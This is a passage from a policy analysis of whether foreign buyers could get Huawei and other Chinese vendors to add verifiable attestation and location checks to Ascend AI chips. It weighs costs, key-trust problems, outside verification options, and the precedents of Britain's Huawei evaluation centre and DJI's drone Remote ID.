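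For now, the smaller vendors also have plenty of demand at home. Cambricon has raised the indicated price of its planned 690 chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX, another designer, has made similar increases. Iluvatar has given ByteDance chips it had set aside for its own use. Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from T-Head, its in-house design unit.

These reports cover Chinese customers and do not establish what Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Moore Threads or Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, sells abroad. These companies' exports are best treated as unknown rather than zero. The most useful figure would be the share of each company's AI chip revenue that comes from foreign customers. A vendor that earned a fifth of its revenue abroad would have a much stronger reason to listen to foreign buyers than Huawei seems to have.

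The cost of developing a feature doesn't depend on how many chips a company sells, so $5 million for firmware is a bigger burden for smaller vendors than for Huawei. Smaller vendors may also struggle to get their chips made. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the November rule and has generally steered those designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive data-centre chip. The companies that most need foreign customers may therefore have few advanced chips to sell.

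### Figures that would reverse the result

An end to the shortage would do the most to change what foreign sales are worth to Chinese chipmakers. Early signs would be unsold 910Cs in China, or a fall in their price towards the 90,000 yuan they cost at the start of 2026. There are some reasons to expect the shortage to end. Sources told Reuters that total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers would slow and that Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

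Huawei's sales could still grow, because Chinese vendors are taking customers from Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects them to have 86% of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Reports put its forecast for the whole market that year at between $67 billion and 646 billion yuan (about $96 billion). Malaysia's entire AI budget is less than 1% of either figure. On the supply side, Huawei is funding Chinese companies that develop lithography machines, but analysts think these companies need several more years to match ASML's machines in mass production.

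If the shortage continues, the export price matters most. To recover $5 million in firmware costs, Huawei would need to charge about 1% more than the Chinese price on a $494 million order, or about 10% more on an order of 3,000 chips. To recover $100 million in hardware costs, it would need to charge 25% more on the larger order, or about three times the Chinese price on the smaller one.

Production cost matters only when Huawei has spare capacity. In that case, if expensive memory raised the cost of a 910C from the assumed $10,000 to $15,000, the gain from the largest possible Malaysian order would fall from $193 million to $42 million. The order would then no longer pay for the hardware, even with spare capacity.

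Several buyers could share the cost of a feature by all asking for it. If Huawei had spare capacity and made a profit of $6,400 a chip, it would recover $100 million after selling about 15,600 extra chips, or roughly five orders of 3,000. If it were at full capacity and charged a 10% premium, it would need to sell about 61,000 chips, or 20 such orders, but there are probably only a handful of suitable projects.

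## Whether outsiders could believe what a Chinese chip reports

Even if several buyers shared the cost of a feature, their US partners would gain from it only if they believed the chips' reports. A data-centre operator would find it hard to forge a report from an Ascend chip, but it would be much easier for Huawei, which designs the chip, installs the secret key and certifies that the key is genuine. A partner that suspects Huawei therefore needs a reason other than Huawei's word to believe the report.

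### How a chip proves what software it is running

Every attestation depends on a root of trust, the hardware and secret key behind all of a device's later claims. The check on a single server usually works like this:

1. Before sale, the manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the company programs the root keys of its Kunpeng server processors into the hardware with eFuses, microscopic links that it can burn once and never restore.
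2. When the server starts, permanent code in the chip checks the first piece of firmware and records a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the firmware produces a completely different one. Each piece of software then checks and records the next one before running it.
3. The verifier sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing this number and the recorded hashes.
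5. The verifier checks the signature. It also follows a chain of certificates, in which the manufacturer's main key vouches for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key vouches for the chip's key.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of values for approved software.

Many servers keep the hashes in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. As Huawei explains, outside software cannot write to the TPM's record directly. The TPM joins each new measurement to the existing value and hashes the result:

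new value = hash(old value + new measurement)

Malicious software that loads late can add to this record, but it can't restore the value that a clean start would have produced. Without the random number in step 3, an operator could save a good report, change the software and then send the old report again.

A valid report covers only the software the server started with. If an intruder later takes control through a flaw in an approved program, the hashes stay the same.

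### How a chip proves where it is

A location check measures how long the chip takes to answer a challenge from a trusted server. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with its own chain of radio links could raise the limit to 1,500 km.

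If the trusted server is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai, where the smuggled Nvidia rack turned up. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, so a signal would take 38 milliseconds to get there and back even through a perfectly straight fibre. But Johor and Jakarta are both within 1,000 km, so the reply would not show which country the chip was in. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 km, which rules out Jakarta but not Singapore itself. Servers in several places can narrow the area further.

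An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean a distant chip or a busy network, so the partner has to decide how many to accept before it asks questions.

The servers are cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. CSIS's estimate for a worldwide network was higher, but it works out to $25,000 per server a year, so four servers around Johor would cost $100,000 a year.

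Protecting the key is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this the main security problem for location checks, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. A cheap computer in Johor with a copy of the key could send fast replies while the chip ran in another country.

Even with perfectly secret keys, the two checks would answer only some of a partner's questions:

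| Question | Attestation | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the chip its owner says it is? | Yes | Yes |
| Which software did it start with? | Yes | No |
| Where is it? | No | Within a certain radius |
| Who owns it? | No | No |
| Who is renting it? | Only the account, if approved software records it | No |
| What is it computing? | Only the program, if approved software measures it | No |
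| What will the customer do with the results? | No | No |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload attestation as still needing research and development before it is secure enough for governance.

### What Huawei says its chips can do

In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) described most of the functions a buyer would need. It said that Ascend chips, and the management chips on their server boards, have built-in roots of trust and check their firmware at start-up. It said that Ascend chips also support remote attestation, can report their identity and security status, and offer confidential computing, which isolates a customer's data and model during processing so that even the server's administrator can't read them.

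If this is accurate, Huawei could use the attestation system it already has for foreign buyers, but it would need to document the system and let outsiders check the reports. A location check could use the existing key and signing function, so the $5 million assumed earlier for such a feature may be too high.

Huawei says it already uses these functions for Celia, its personal assistant. A user's device sends data to a cloud server only after the server passes attestation, and the model runs in the protected part of an Ascend chip. This is evidence that the functions work, but not that outsiders should trust them, because Huawei's software is checking Huawei's hardware.

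The white paper offers no warranty for its claims and says that purchased products may not include every feature it describes. It also discusses Ascend chips as a family. A ministry buying the 910C should therefore ask for a demonstration on that model in which its own staff send the random numbers.

Huawei also says that its boot firmware and several other components have passed Common Criteria evaluations at levels "EAL4/5+". Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories test a product against defined security claims, at levels from 1 to 7. These evaluations are the best independent support for Huawei's account. But a certificate applies to particular components and versions, and a partner would need to read it to find out whether the laboratory examined how Huawei handles keys in its factories.

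Huawei's release notes show that some of the software is less advanced than the hardware description suggests. Version 25.3.0 of its confidential-computing package gave a protected virtual machine direct access to a single 310P, a smaller Ascend chip. Version 26.0.RC1 added support for running a model on a single Ascend card in a protected container. The 2025 white paper described protection across a whole cluster as a future development.

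This limitation is serious for an American developer that wants to protect a large model spread over many chips. It matters much less to a ministry that wants to count its chips, because 3,000 chips can each sign a report.

Huawei is also familiar with the international approach to attestation. One of its engineers, Wei Pan, co-wrote RFC 9334 with four others. This 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document describes how the parts of an attestation system fit together. It is a general design and doesn't specify a message format for AI chips, so Huawei's involvement doesn't show that an outside verifier could read an Ascend report. More usefully, Huawei says that one Kunpeng hardware framework supports both the international TPM standard and Chinese alternatives, so it has already designed servers that can use different security standards in different markets.

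Other Chinese vendors have some of the same parts. Hygon's server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory and attest to its state, but they are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators. Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing* includes a guide to using the MX C500, a card from MetaX, with a protected virtual machine on a Kunpeng server. This protects the software on the Kunpeng server but doesn't show that the MetaX card can sign its own report.

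### How Nvidia compares

Nvidia's system has a similar structure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the H100 during manufacture, start-up code that checks signed firmware, and attestation reports that a protected part of the server's main processor can verify. Like Huawei, Nvidia makes its own chips and controls the certificates.

Nvidia's main technical lead is in how many chips its confidential computing can protect together. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet work across several chips. Nvidia has since extended it, and in January 2026 it announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. Nvidia also publishes tools that let customers verify reports locally, although Nvidia supplies the list of approved values.

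Nvidia's optional location software uses these attestation features and estimates a chip's position from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips. Huawei could build something similar, but a US partner would be very unlikely to accept an estimate from servers that Huawei ran.

A partner would probably accept Nvidia's certificates and reject Huawei's even if the two systems were technically identical. American officials can investigate Nvidia, demand its records and prosecute its staff if it lies to them. They have much less power over Huawei than Beijing does. A Chinese buyer would probably trust Huawei over Nvidia for the same reason, which helps to explain Beijing's suspicion of tracking features in Nvidia chips.

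### The problem of Huawei's keys

Kunpeng servers use Huawei's own root public key to check firmware at start-up. Huawei holds the matching private key, so it decides which firmware counts as genuine. If it also controls the certificates for Ascend chips, it could deceive a verifier by certifying a key that isn't in a real chip, keeping a copy of a real chip's key, or approving firmware that records false measurements.

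Suppose a dishonest contractor sells 100 of the 3,000 Ascend chips whose reports the Malaysian ministry must send to its partner, and the buyer is a company in Shanghai. The missing chips could still answer challenges over the internet, so attestation alone might not expose the sale. A location check from Singapore would expose it, because replies from Shanghai would take at least 38 milliseconds, longer than replies from Malaysia should take. The contractor cannot fake faster replies without the chips' keys.

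Huawei could easily hide the fact that 100 chips were missing. It could certify 100 new keys, put them on an ordinary computer in the ministry's building, and use that computer to send the missing chips' reports. The partner would still receive 3,000 valid reports from the right place.

Huawei's attestation would therefore be fairly good evidence about the operator but poor evidence about Huawei. It would still be useful, because Huawei has little reason to help a contractor steal from a customer and could lose many foreign sales if caught. But a partner would learn almost nothing from it about whether Beijing had ordered Huawei to hide something, such as a Chinese military company's use of the site.

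Some Western buyers have a milder version of this problem. CNCF, an industry foundation for open-source cloud software, points out (2025) that confidential computing on Intel and AMD processors ties attestation to those companies. It asks whether a customer could partly separate the root of trust from the vendor without losing security. A US partner considering Huawei would need much greater separation.

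### A verifier run by the buyer

The easiest remedy is for buyers to check the reports themselves. In Huawei's cloud, the company's own key-management service verifies the report before decrypting a customer's data, according to Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation*. The customer therefore relies on Huawei both to produce the evidence and to judge it.

An operator with its own servers has more control. In 2022, the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* described software that gathers attestation reports from many Kunpeng servers on a dedicated management server. A ministry could run such software, write its own list of approved firmware and pass the original signed reports to its partner. It might need a small team for a few months, plus Huawei's help to extend the system to Ascend chips.

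The ministry would then find out first if a server failed a check, and Huawei could not hide the failure by changing the verifier. But Huawei would still supply the certificates and the approved hashes. If it released the firmware's source code and exact build instructions, the ministry could compile the firmware, calculate the hashes itself, and search the code for hidden functions. Huawei might object that the code would reveal too much about the chip. Access to the code also would not prove that the chip had reported the hashes accurately.

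### Keys and designs from outside Huawei

A third party could issue the certificates instead of Huawei. After delivery, an engineer from a laboratory or regional body would connect to each Ascend chip, have it generate a new key, and then sign a certificate for that key. Because the engineer would certify only chips that were physically present, Huawei could not add chips that don't exist. Ascend chips would have to accept outside certificates, and if they don't already, Huawei would have to add that function.

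The new key would still be vulnerable because it would be inside a chip that Huawei designed. A hidden function could copy the key, or the chip could generate keys that Huawei could predict. The engineer could make prediction harder by supplying some of the random data, but would still need evidence that the chip had used it.

A simpler option, which might work with current servers, is to get the root of trust from another company. Huawei says Ascend servers work with standard TPMs, which companies outside China also make. A ministry could choose a TPM from a supplier that its US partner trusts, and Huawei would have no copy of that TPM's key. However, the TPM can sign only the measurements it receives, and the first of those come from Huawei's start-up code. It also identifies only the server, not the AI cards inside, so someone could remove the cards and leave the TPM in place.

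Huawei could also build a root of trust from a published design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for their security processor. Anyone can study such a design, so a back door would be harder to hide in it. But a buyer would still need proof that the factory had followed the published design and added nothing. Huawei could also still control the certificates.

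An open root of trust would also need new silicon. The first Ascend chip to include one might be the 970 in 2028, based on the earlier estimate for hardware changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows four years after development for on-chip governance mechanisms to reach enough chips. By then, many of today's interested buyers would have bought something else.

### Taking sampled chips apart

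Laboratories can check whether a chip matches its design by opening it and imaging its circuits. This destroys the chip, so they would test only a sample. An inspector should choose the sample at random after delivery, because Huawei could otherwise supply specially prepared chips for testing.

The number depends on how many chips someone might have altered. For a delivery of 3,000, a laboratory that wanted a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip would need:

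| Altered chips in the delivery | Chips to sample | Cost of the chips at $16,400 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 1 | $16,400 |
| 150 (5%) | 58 | about $950,000 |
| 30 (1%) | 284 | about $4.7 million |

These costs exclude the laboratory's work and assume that it will recognise any altered chip it examines. That assumption is weakest in the first row. If Huawei put the same hidden function in every chip, the samples would all look alike. To find the function, the laboratory would need the original design files, reason to trust them, and time to study billions of transistors.

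Sampling is therefore better at catching a few chips modified for a particular customer than at catching a back door in the whole product line. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a four-level system for auditing AI that puts destructive hardware testing at the highest level. The researchers who proposed the system said this level was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

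An American laboratory could probably start this work now under BIS's exception for technical analysis. Britain also has some relevant experience from its long inspection of Huawei's telecoms equipment.

### An independent processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose putting the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate security processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would sign the reports with its own key. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of the key.

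This is the most complete answer to the problem of Huawei's keys, because the partner would no longer depend on a signature from Huawei's chip. Even if the Ascend chip reported false information about itself, the independent processor would observe its traffic directly. The partner would have to trust the processor and enclosure instead, so Petrie and colleagues want an open design and a supply chain that every party can monitor. An enclosure made in the United States might worry Malaysia even if it satisfied Washington, which is a reason to use a supplier in a third country.

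The proposal is far from being a product. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and say strong physical protection could take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has published how much performance the AI chip would lose when all its traffic passes through another processor.

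That loss could be especially serious for Ascend, because Huawei relies on fast links between large numbers of weaker chips. The links use proprietary technology, called Unified Bus in the latest systems, so outside engineers would need Huawei's specifications. They would also have to agree with Huawei on cooling and repairs, since a technician who opened the enclosure would set off the tamper response.

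Buyers might have their own objection to one version of the design, in which the processor stops the AI chip from working unless it installs a firmware update every few months. Whoever controlled the updates could shut down a ministry's computing. A government buyer would want the version that only observes and signs, even though it would get security fixes more slowly.

Complete protection may also be unnecessary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for hardware that reliably reveals tampering, which would provide assurance similar to that of international nuclear inspections. An enclosure that a skilled team could open, but not reseal without leaving marks, would be easier to build and might be enough if inspectors visited regularly.

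### Checks that do not depend on the chip

A US partner could avoid most of the problem by monitoring the data centre without relying on the chips' own reports. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. If Malaysia installed 3,000 Ascend 910Cs as CloudMatrix 384 systems, inspectors would have only about eight systems to watch. Inspections are practical at a single site, though they take a lot of labour across a whole country.

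External power meters and network monitors could also provide some evidence about the workload by showing roughly how hard a cluster is working and how much data it exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that such methods might cover chips without their own security features, but they call it an open question whether the methods would always work. An operator might disguise one kind of work as another.

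A limit on network connections is harder to evade. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A group could answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables and switches but not the customer's code, and they would not have to trust anything the chips reported.

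A site with 3,000 chips would need 24 such groups. The limits would hurt Ascend customers more than Nvidia customers, because a CloudMatrix system gets much of its performance from closely connecting 384 chips. The limits might be acceptable to a ministry that only wanted to run existing models, but not to one that hoped to train its own.

For a site that opened in 2027, a believable arrangement would probably combine cameras and occasional inspections, a trusted server nearby, a TPM from another supplier, and Ascend reports that the ministry itself checked. It could give a partner good evidence of how many chips were there and some evidence of what software they ran, but it would not rule out a hidden function in the chips. Most of the credible evidence would come from equipment and people outside Huawei, so a buyer would need Huawei's documentation and cooperation more than a new chip.

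## Earlier cases in which foreign buyers changed Chinese products

From 2010, Huawei let specialists in Banbury, England, examine its telecoms equipment under an agreement with the British government. The government let phone companies buy the equipment partly because of these inspections. DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market for small drones, later made its drones broadcast their position because American regulators required it. Both companies made real changes for a foreign market and later faced bans there.

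### When one market's rules spread abroad

The best-known account of how one market can change products everywhere comes from Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, asked why companies around the world follow European Union rules on matters such as privacy and the environment when no treaty obliges them to. A company has to follow the rules to sell in Europe, and if one product is cheaper to make than two, it follows them elsewhere as well. In Bradford's account, this happens only under five conditions:

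1. The market is so large that companies don't want to lose it.
2. The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. The regulator chooses strict standards.
4. Whatever it regulates cannot easily move to another country.
5. Making different versions for different markets is difficult or expensive.

The countries interested in Ascend chips are too small a market, even combined, to make Huawei change its products. Huawei can't fill all its Chinese orders, so if it lost these buyers it could sell the same chips in China.

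Regulatory capacity is also scarce. A small team could check the signatures on a ministry's attestation reports, but examining the firmware behind them takes much more expertise. The British centre had about 40 staff, who needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and it expected trouble recruiting. No interested government appears to have set strict standards for Chinese AI chips. Malaysia's request for customer records after the smuggling case concerned American chips.

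The condition about movement is only partly met in AI computing. Europeans will not emigrate to escape a privacy law, so companies that want to sell to them have to obey it. Investors can move their money much more easily. A data-centre company that dislikes Malaysia's rules can build in Indonesia, and many of its customers can rent the machines there instead. A sovereign cloud has to stay in the country, so it could not easily escape a demanding rule, but it contains a small share of the country's chips.

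### Export-only versions

The cost of making separate versions matters most for AI chips. When the EU required phones to have a USB-C port, Apple changed the iPhone's port worldwide, presumably because making two kinds of iPhone would have cost more. Huawei could much more easily limit a governance feature to exported chips if the feature was in the firmware. The same factory could make identical chips, then load different firmware onto those bound for Malaysia and Inner Mongolia. Huawei could also put the feature in every chip and burn an eFuse to disable it permanently in chips sold in China.

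Chipmakers already tailor products in this way. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and Huawei's Kunpeng servers can use either international or Chinese security standards. Whether Huawei would sell one version or two depends on which costs less:

cost of two versions = extra firmware work

cost of one version = chips sold at home × loss per chip + any trouble with Beijing

Suppose Huawei sells 300,000 chips a year in China at $16,400 each, and maintaining separate firmware costs $2 million a year. If a security feature slows the chips by 1% and customers pay 1% less for them, including it in chips sold in China would cost Huawei about $49 million a year, so Huawei would make an export-only version. If the feature has no effect on speed, a single version would save $2 million a year, but that is too little to justify even a mild dispute with Beijing.

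If a verification feature needed new circuits, a separate export chip would require its own manufacturing masks and testing, which are expensive for an advanced chip. Huawei would probably put the circuits in every chip and switch them on only for export. Chips in China would then contain the verification hardware but not use it, and Huawei could switch it on later unless it had burned an eFuse to disable it.

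An export-only version would be enough for the buyers. A ministry with 3,000 Ascend chips needs reports only from those chips, and Beijing has less reason to object if chips sold in China stay the same. But most of the world's Ascend chips would lack the feature. A foreign company that wanted to avoid reporting might also buy home-market chips through a reseller in China. And because few people would use or study the export firmware, its flaws could go unnoticed for longer.

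### Britain's evaluation centre

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later approved its work programme. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. An oversight board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a senior Huawei executive as deputy, advised the government on whether the arrangement was working.

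Huawei opened itself to inspection. It approved the centre's new building to hold all of Huawei's source code, and the centre evaluated 42 products in 2019. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Britain may have been able to scrutinise Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's.

The inspections did much less to improve the products. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security, but in its *Annual Report 2018* it could give only "limited assurance".

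A major reason was that the inspectors couldn't connect the code they read to the equipment in use. Programmers write source code, and a build process turns it into a binary, the program that a machine runs. The inspectors needed to build a binary from Huawei's source code and show that it was equivalent to the one in British networks, a test called binary equivalence. But Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same binary from the same code. After much work, Huawei and the centre achieved a repeatable build of one broadband product. No British operator could use that version at the time because it depended on other versions that their networks didn't have, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*.

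A foreign ministry that wanted to calculate the hashes of Ascend firmware itself would face the same problem, because it would need a working build process as well as the source code. The British centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds by the end of 2019, nine years after it opened. Ascend firmware is probably simpler than mobile network software, so the work might go faster, but a ministry should ask for a repeatable build before it signs a contract.

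The 2019 report was the harshest of the series. In 2018 the centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, and some it had found in earlier versions were still there. The NCSC found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering, which the board called an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The sum is 20 times the assumed cost of adding tamper protection to an Ascend chip, which suggests how much Huawei will promise when it has a large foreign business to protect.

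The NCSC ordered specific remedies for some serious faults. In 2019 HCSEC found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*, Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in the process, so the NCSC told the company to rewrite the code.

Huawei also had to replace an outdated operating system on a very large number of circuit boards. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to fix. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* calls this progress remarkable during a pandemic. Huawei had also fixed every vulnerability that HCSEC reported that year, but the Oversight Board found "no overall improvement" towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

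Huawei was therefore much better at correcting specific faults than at changing how it wrote software. This is mildly encouraging for a buyer who wants attestation, because requiring each server to sign a report is a specific request. But the reports would not reveal an intruder who got in after start-up by exploiting carelessly written firmware.

The NCSC also expected Huawei to supply one version of each product to all British operators and to sell that version widely abroad. In 2019 the centre instead had to analyse five versions of a 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all belonged to a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on inspections in other countries. If Malaysia, Thailand and Egypt each received different Ascend firmware, each would have to pay for its own inspection.

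### Why Britain still removed the equipment

Despite the harsh reports, Britain decided in January 2020 to let operators keep buying Huawei's 5G equipment. Operators could not use it in the most sensitive parts of their networks, and it could make up at most 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices. The NCSC (2020) judged that suppliers like Huawei posed a higher risk and advised operators to buy from them only under a plan the NCSC had designed, which for Huawei included the centre.

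This case was very close to the precedent that the argument about Ascend chips needs. A close American ally accepted Huawei equipment against Washington's wishes, on conditions that included inspection, but the policy lasted less than six months.

On 15 May 2020, the United States extended its controls to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American technology. The NCSC had thought it could manage the effects of earlier sanctions, because Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with its own designs. The new rule threatened the production of those designs. The rule might also stop Huawei from sending the centre the products and technical information it needed for its inspections, because the centre was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List.

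The NCSC considered what Huawei could do next:

- It could ignore the American rule, which Huawei said it would not do and Britain would not accept.
- It could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but the NCSC doubted that it could do this safely, and Washington could easily block those processors too.
- It could make chips without American technology, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The inspectors would then have to examine unfamiliar design tools as well as the products.
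- It could hope that Washington would relax the sanctions, which the NCSC thought unlikely.

The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible. On 14 July ministers banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives the American sanctions as the reason.

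Others put more weight on politics. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, described the government as giving in to the United States and to many of its own members of parliament. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, also mentioned the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong.

The technical explanation fits the ban on new purchases well, since the NCSC had accepted Huawei's equipment in January and changed its advice only after the American rule. It fits the removal of installed equipment less well, because the NCSC said the rule did not affect maintenance of that equipment, although it worried that later sanctions might. Politics therefore probably contributed to the decision to remove everything. Under either explanation, Huawei could not have prevented that decision by passing more inspections.

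Ascend chips would be harder to inspect than the equipment that Britain accepted in January 2020. Huawei already makes them under the kind of sanctions that worried the NCSC, using a Chinese foundry, so a foreign laboratory would have to deal with the resulting changes from the beginning. Huawei should also not own the laboratory. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC had to transfer the British centre to a new company that was not on the Entity List to keep it running.

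The removal has been slow. In October 2022 the government sent legal orders to 35 telecoms companies, and *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reported that replacing the equipment had taken longer than expected. The public has also learned less about the equipment that remains. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published no oversight report since 2021.

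### Brussels and industry certification

In March 2019 Huawei opened a transparency centre in Brussels where other European customers could examine source code and test products. It also put 5G equipment through NESAS, a security scheme from the mobile industry association GSMA, in which independent auditors review how a company develops its products and laboratories test them.

A shared centre or certificate is cheaper for Huawei than a separate centre like Banbury's in every country, and small buyers can use it without hiring 40 specialists. A group of Ascend customers might reasonably ask for something similar. But visitors to a vendor's own centre have much less control over what they see than the NCSC had over the British programme, and a certificate covers only particular versions. Neither can satisfy an origin requirement like the one the EU is now considering.

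### Drones that broadcast their location

DJI is the closest example of a Chinese company adding a location feature for a foreign government. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most drones in American airspace to broadcast their identity and location. The agency had also proposed requiring drones to report over a network, but dropped this from the final rule.

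The broadcast works much like a car's number plate. DJI says that each drone sends its serial number, position and altitude by radio, and that anyone nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone or tablet. Only authorised officials can use the serial number to look up the owner in the FAA's records.

DJI complied quickly. In September 2022, 20 months after the FAA published the rule, it became the first manufacturer to win approval, which covered seven models. DJI (2022) said that new drones of those models would comply without further action and that existing owners would get a free firmware update. Owners of older drones could attach a separate module. DJI complied well before some of its customers did, and the FAA later delayed enforcement until March 2024 (DroneDJ, 2023).

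The FAA relied mostly on manufacturers to show that their products complied, but it could withdraw its acceptance. It cancelled the declaration for one DJI model, the Mavic Pro Platinum, about six months after accepting it (FAA, 2023). A foreign ministry could copy this arrangement for Ascend chips. Huawei would declare that a chip model produced valid reports, and the ministry would test some of the chips and stop accepting the model if they failed.

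The function also reached Europe, but apparently not through Bradford's mechanism. In August 2022, DJI received the first European C1 certificate, which gives a drone's owner more freedom to fly, and applied it to existing drones through firmware. EU rules separately require drones in that class to broadcast their identity. DJI therefore got one approval for each set of rules, and firmware made it easy to treat each market differently.

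Beijing had little reason to object. A drone broadcasting its position over Texas reveals nothing about China, and since January 2024 China's own regulations have required small drones to broadcast identification in flight.

The new function did not improve DJI's standing with the US government. The Commerce Department had put the company on the Entity List in December 2020, just before the FAA published its rule. Drone News Africa suggested that DJI complied early to regain favour with American officials after years of suspicion about espionage. But the Defense Department added DJI to its list of Chinese military companies in October 2022, the month after the first approvals. Drone Nomad's *FAA Remote ID compliance* describes a later ban by the Federal Communications Commission that affects new DJI imports.

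DJI met the FAA's requirement for a broadcast safeguard, but other parts of the US government objected to DJI because it was Chinese, which the broadcasts could not change. Similarly, an Ascend buyer could satisfy one US agency with location reports and find that another still opposed the chips.

### How AI chips differ

| | Huawei equipment in Britain | DJI drones in the United States | Ascend chips abroad |
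|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the condition | A government with influence over every major operator | The regulator of the country's airspace | No one yet; probably a single ministry or operator |
| Vendor's need for exports | High | High | Low while Chinese demand exceeds supply |
| Cost of complying | A centre with about 40 staff, plus years of repairs | Mostly firmware | Firmware for basic reports, new hardware for stronger protection |
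| Beijing's attitude | Allowed inspection; strongly opposed the ban | Little reason to object | Suspicious of tracking in American chips; unclear on exports |
| Access to the market | Open on conditions until 2020 | New restrictions after DJI complied | American warnings before any large sale |

The difference in how much the vendor needs exports weakens the argument most. Huawei earned about two-thirds of its revenue outside China in 2010, and DJI sold most of the small drones that Americans bought, so both had large foreign businesses to lose. Huawei has no such business in AI chips, so a buyer can offer it future sales but can't threaten to end existing ones.

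The buyers in these cases also had more leverage because their governments were involved. The FAA could get DJI to add a broadcast because it decided which drones people were allowed to fly, which no single American drone owner could have done. Individual British operators would likewise have struggled to get Huawei's source code without their government's support. A Malaysian data centre that asked for attestation on its own would have as little leverage as a single drone owner.

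Beijing may also be more protective of AI chips than of drones or telecoms equipment. It let Huawei show source code to people with British intelligence clearances, a useful precedent for inspecting Ascend firmware. But Huawei agreed to that in 2010, long before American sanctions made its chip designs so sensitive. A detailed inspection now could help the United States find out which foreign tools and suppliers Huawei still depends on.

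The drone broadcast also requires much less trust than an attestation. A drone's owner may be able to disable the broadcast with modified firmware, but a police officer who sees the drone and receives no signal knows something is wrong. Nobody outside a data centre can see a chip that has stopped reporting, or tell if Huawei has certified a key for a chip that doesn't exist. DJI's speed is therefore good evidence that a Chinese company can add a simple location function within two years, but weak evidence that Huawei could make one a US partner would trust.

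A later ban does not necessarily undo the change to the product. DJI drones that Americans already own can keep broadcasting. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* described the British centre as still operating after the government had ordered Huawei's 5G equipment removed. If Malaysia obtained verifiable Ascend chips and Washington then stopped further purchases, the chips already in the country could keep sending reports until they wore out.

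## Market pressure compared with agreements between governments

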